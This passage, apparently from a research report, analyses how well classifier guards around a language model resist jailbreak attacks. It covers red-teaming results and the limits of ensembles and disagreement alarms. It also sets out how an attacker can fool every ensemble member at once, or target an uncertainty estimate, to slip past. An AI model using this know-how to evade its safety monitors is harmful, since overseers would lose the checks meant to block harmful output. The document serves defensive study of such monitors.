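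The last rate is based on one vulnerability. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for the probe is even weaker, since attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average.

The watched models also differed between tests, and before testing the cascade Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the reward for attacks that worked on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the watched model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

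Participants in the programme spent about 1,700 hours attacking the production system, and none found an attack that made it answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. No one in the programme had found such an attack on the cascade either, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A rate per attempt describes how hard a system is for a particular group to attack, and people with more skill or better tools may succeed at a very different rate.

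### Classifiers that fail on different inputs

Combining classifiers helps against an attack only if the attack doesn't fool them all. Suppose a filter averages two classifiers' logits and flags anything above zero, and both classifiers give a harmful exchange a logit of 3. If an attack lowers one logit to −2, the average is 0.5 and the filter still flags the exchange, but if it lowers both to −2, the average is −2 and the exchange passes.

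Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a small language-model classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone, though they tested this on the same recorded attacks they used to choose the weights. Combining two language-model classifiers gave only a modest improvement and took more compute to run. The probe and the small classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did, as measured by rank correlation, so their errors were more independent.

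Low correlation alone isn't enough, since random scores would have almost no correlation with any other scores and would add nothing. The probe helped because it was also nearly as good as the small classifier. But the recorded attacks were fixed and weren't designed to fool this combination. The production system's red-teamers could adapt, but there was no matching test without the probe.

Evidence from the automatic judges is less encouraging for ensembles. Schwinn and colleagues averaged the judges' scores and found no clear correlation with human ratings. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate on a balanced set, but only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have been the same on those answers. Shared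 weaknesses are unsurprising, since all four judges are language models trained to detect harmful content.

An attacker who drives an ensemble's average score close to zero also leaves little disagreement to detect. If five members have a mean score of 0.01, their scores sum to 0.05, so no member can score higher than that. A disagreement alarm would have to react to differences among very low scores, which ordinary harmless text also produces. Disagreement is more useful when the attacker has lowered only one member's score and the others are still high.

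Research on whether attacks raise uncertainty estimates comes mainly from image classifiers, and the results conflict. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that standard attacks made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, less accurate and less uncertain on most of 16 datasets. By contrast, *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty rose sharply when similar attacks targeted a face classifier. Both studies used attacks meant to change the model's answer. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows, in tests on a network that recognises handwritten digits, that an attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate itself. A developer who wants to use disagreement between guards as an alarm would need to test it against attackers who know about the alarm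 and try to avoid triggering it.
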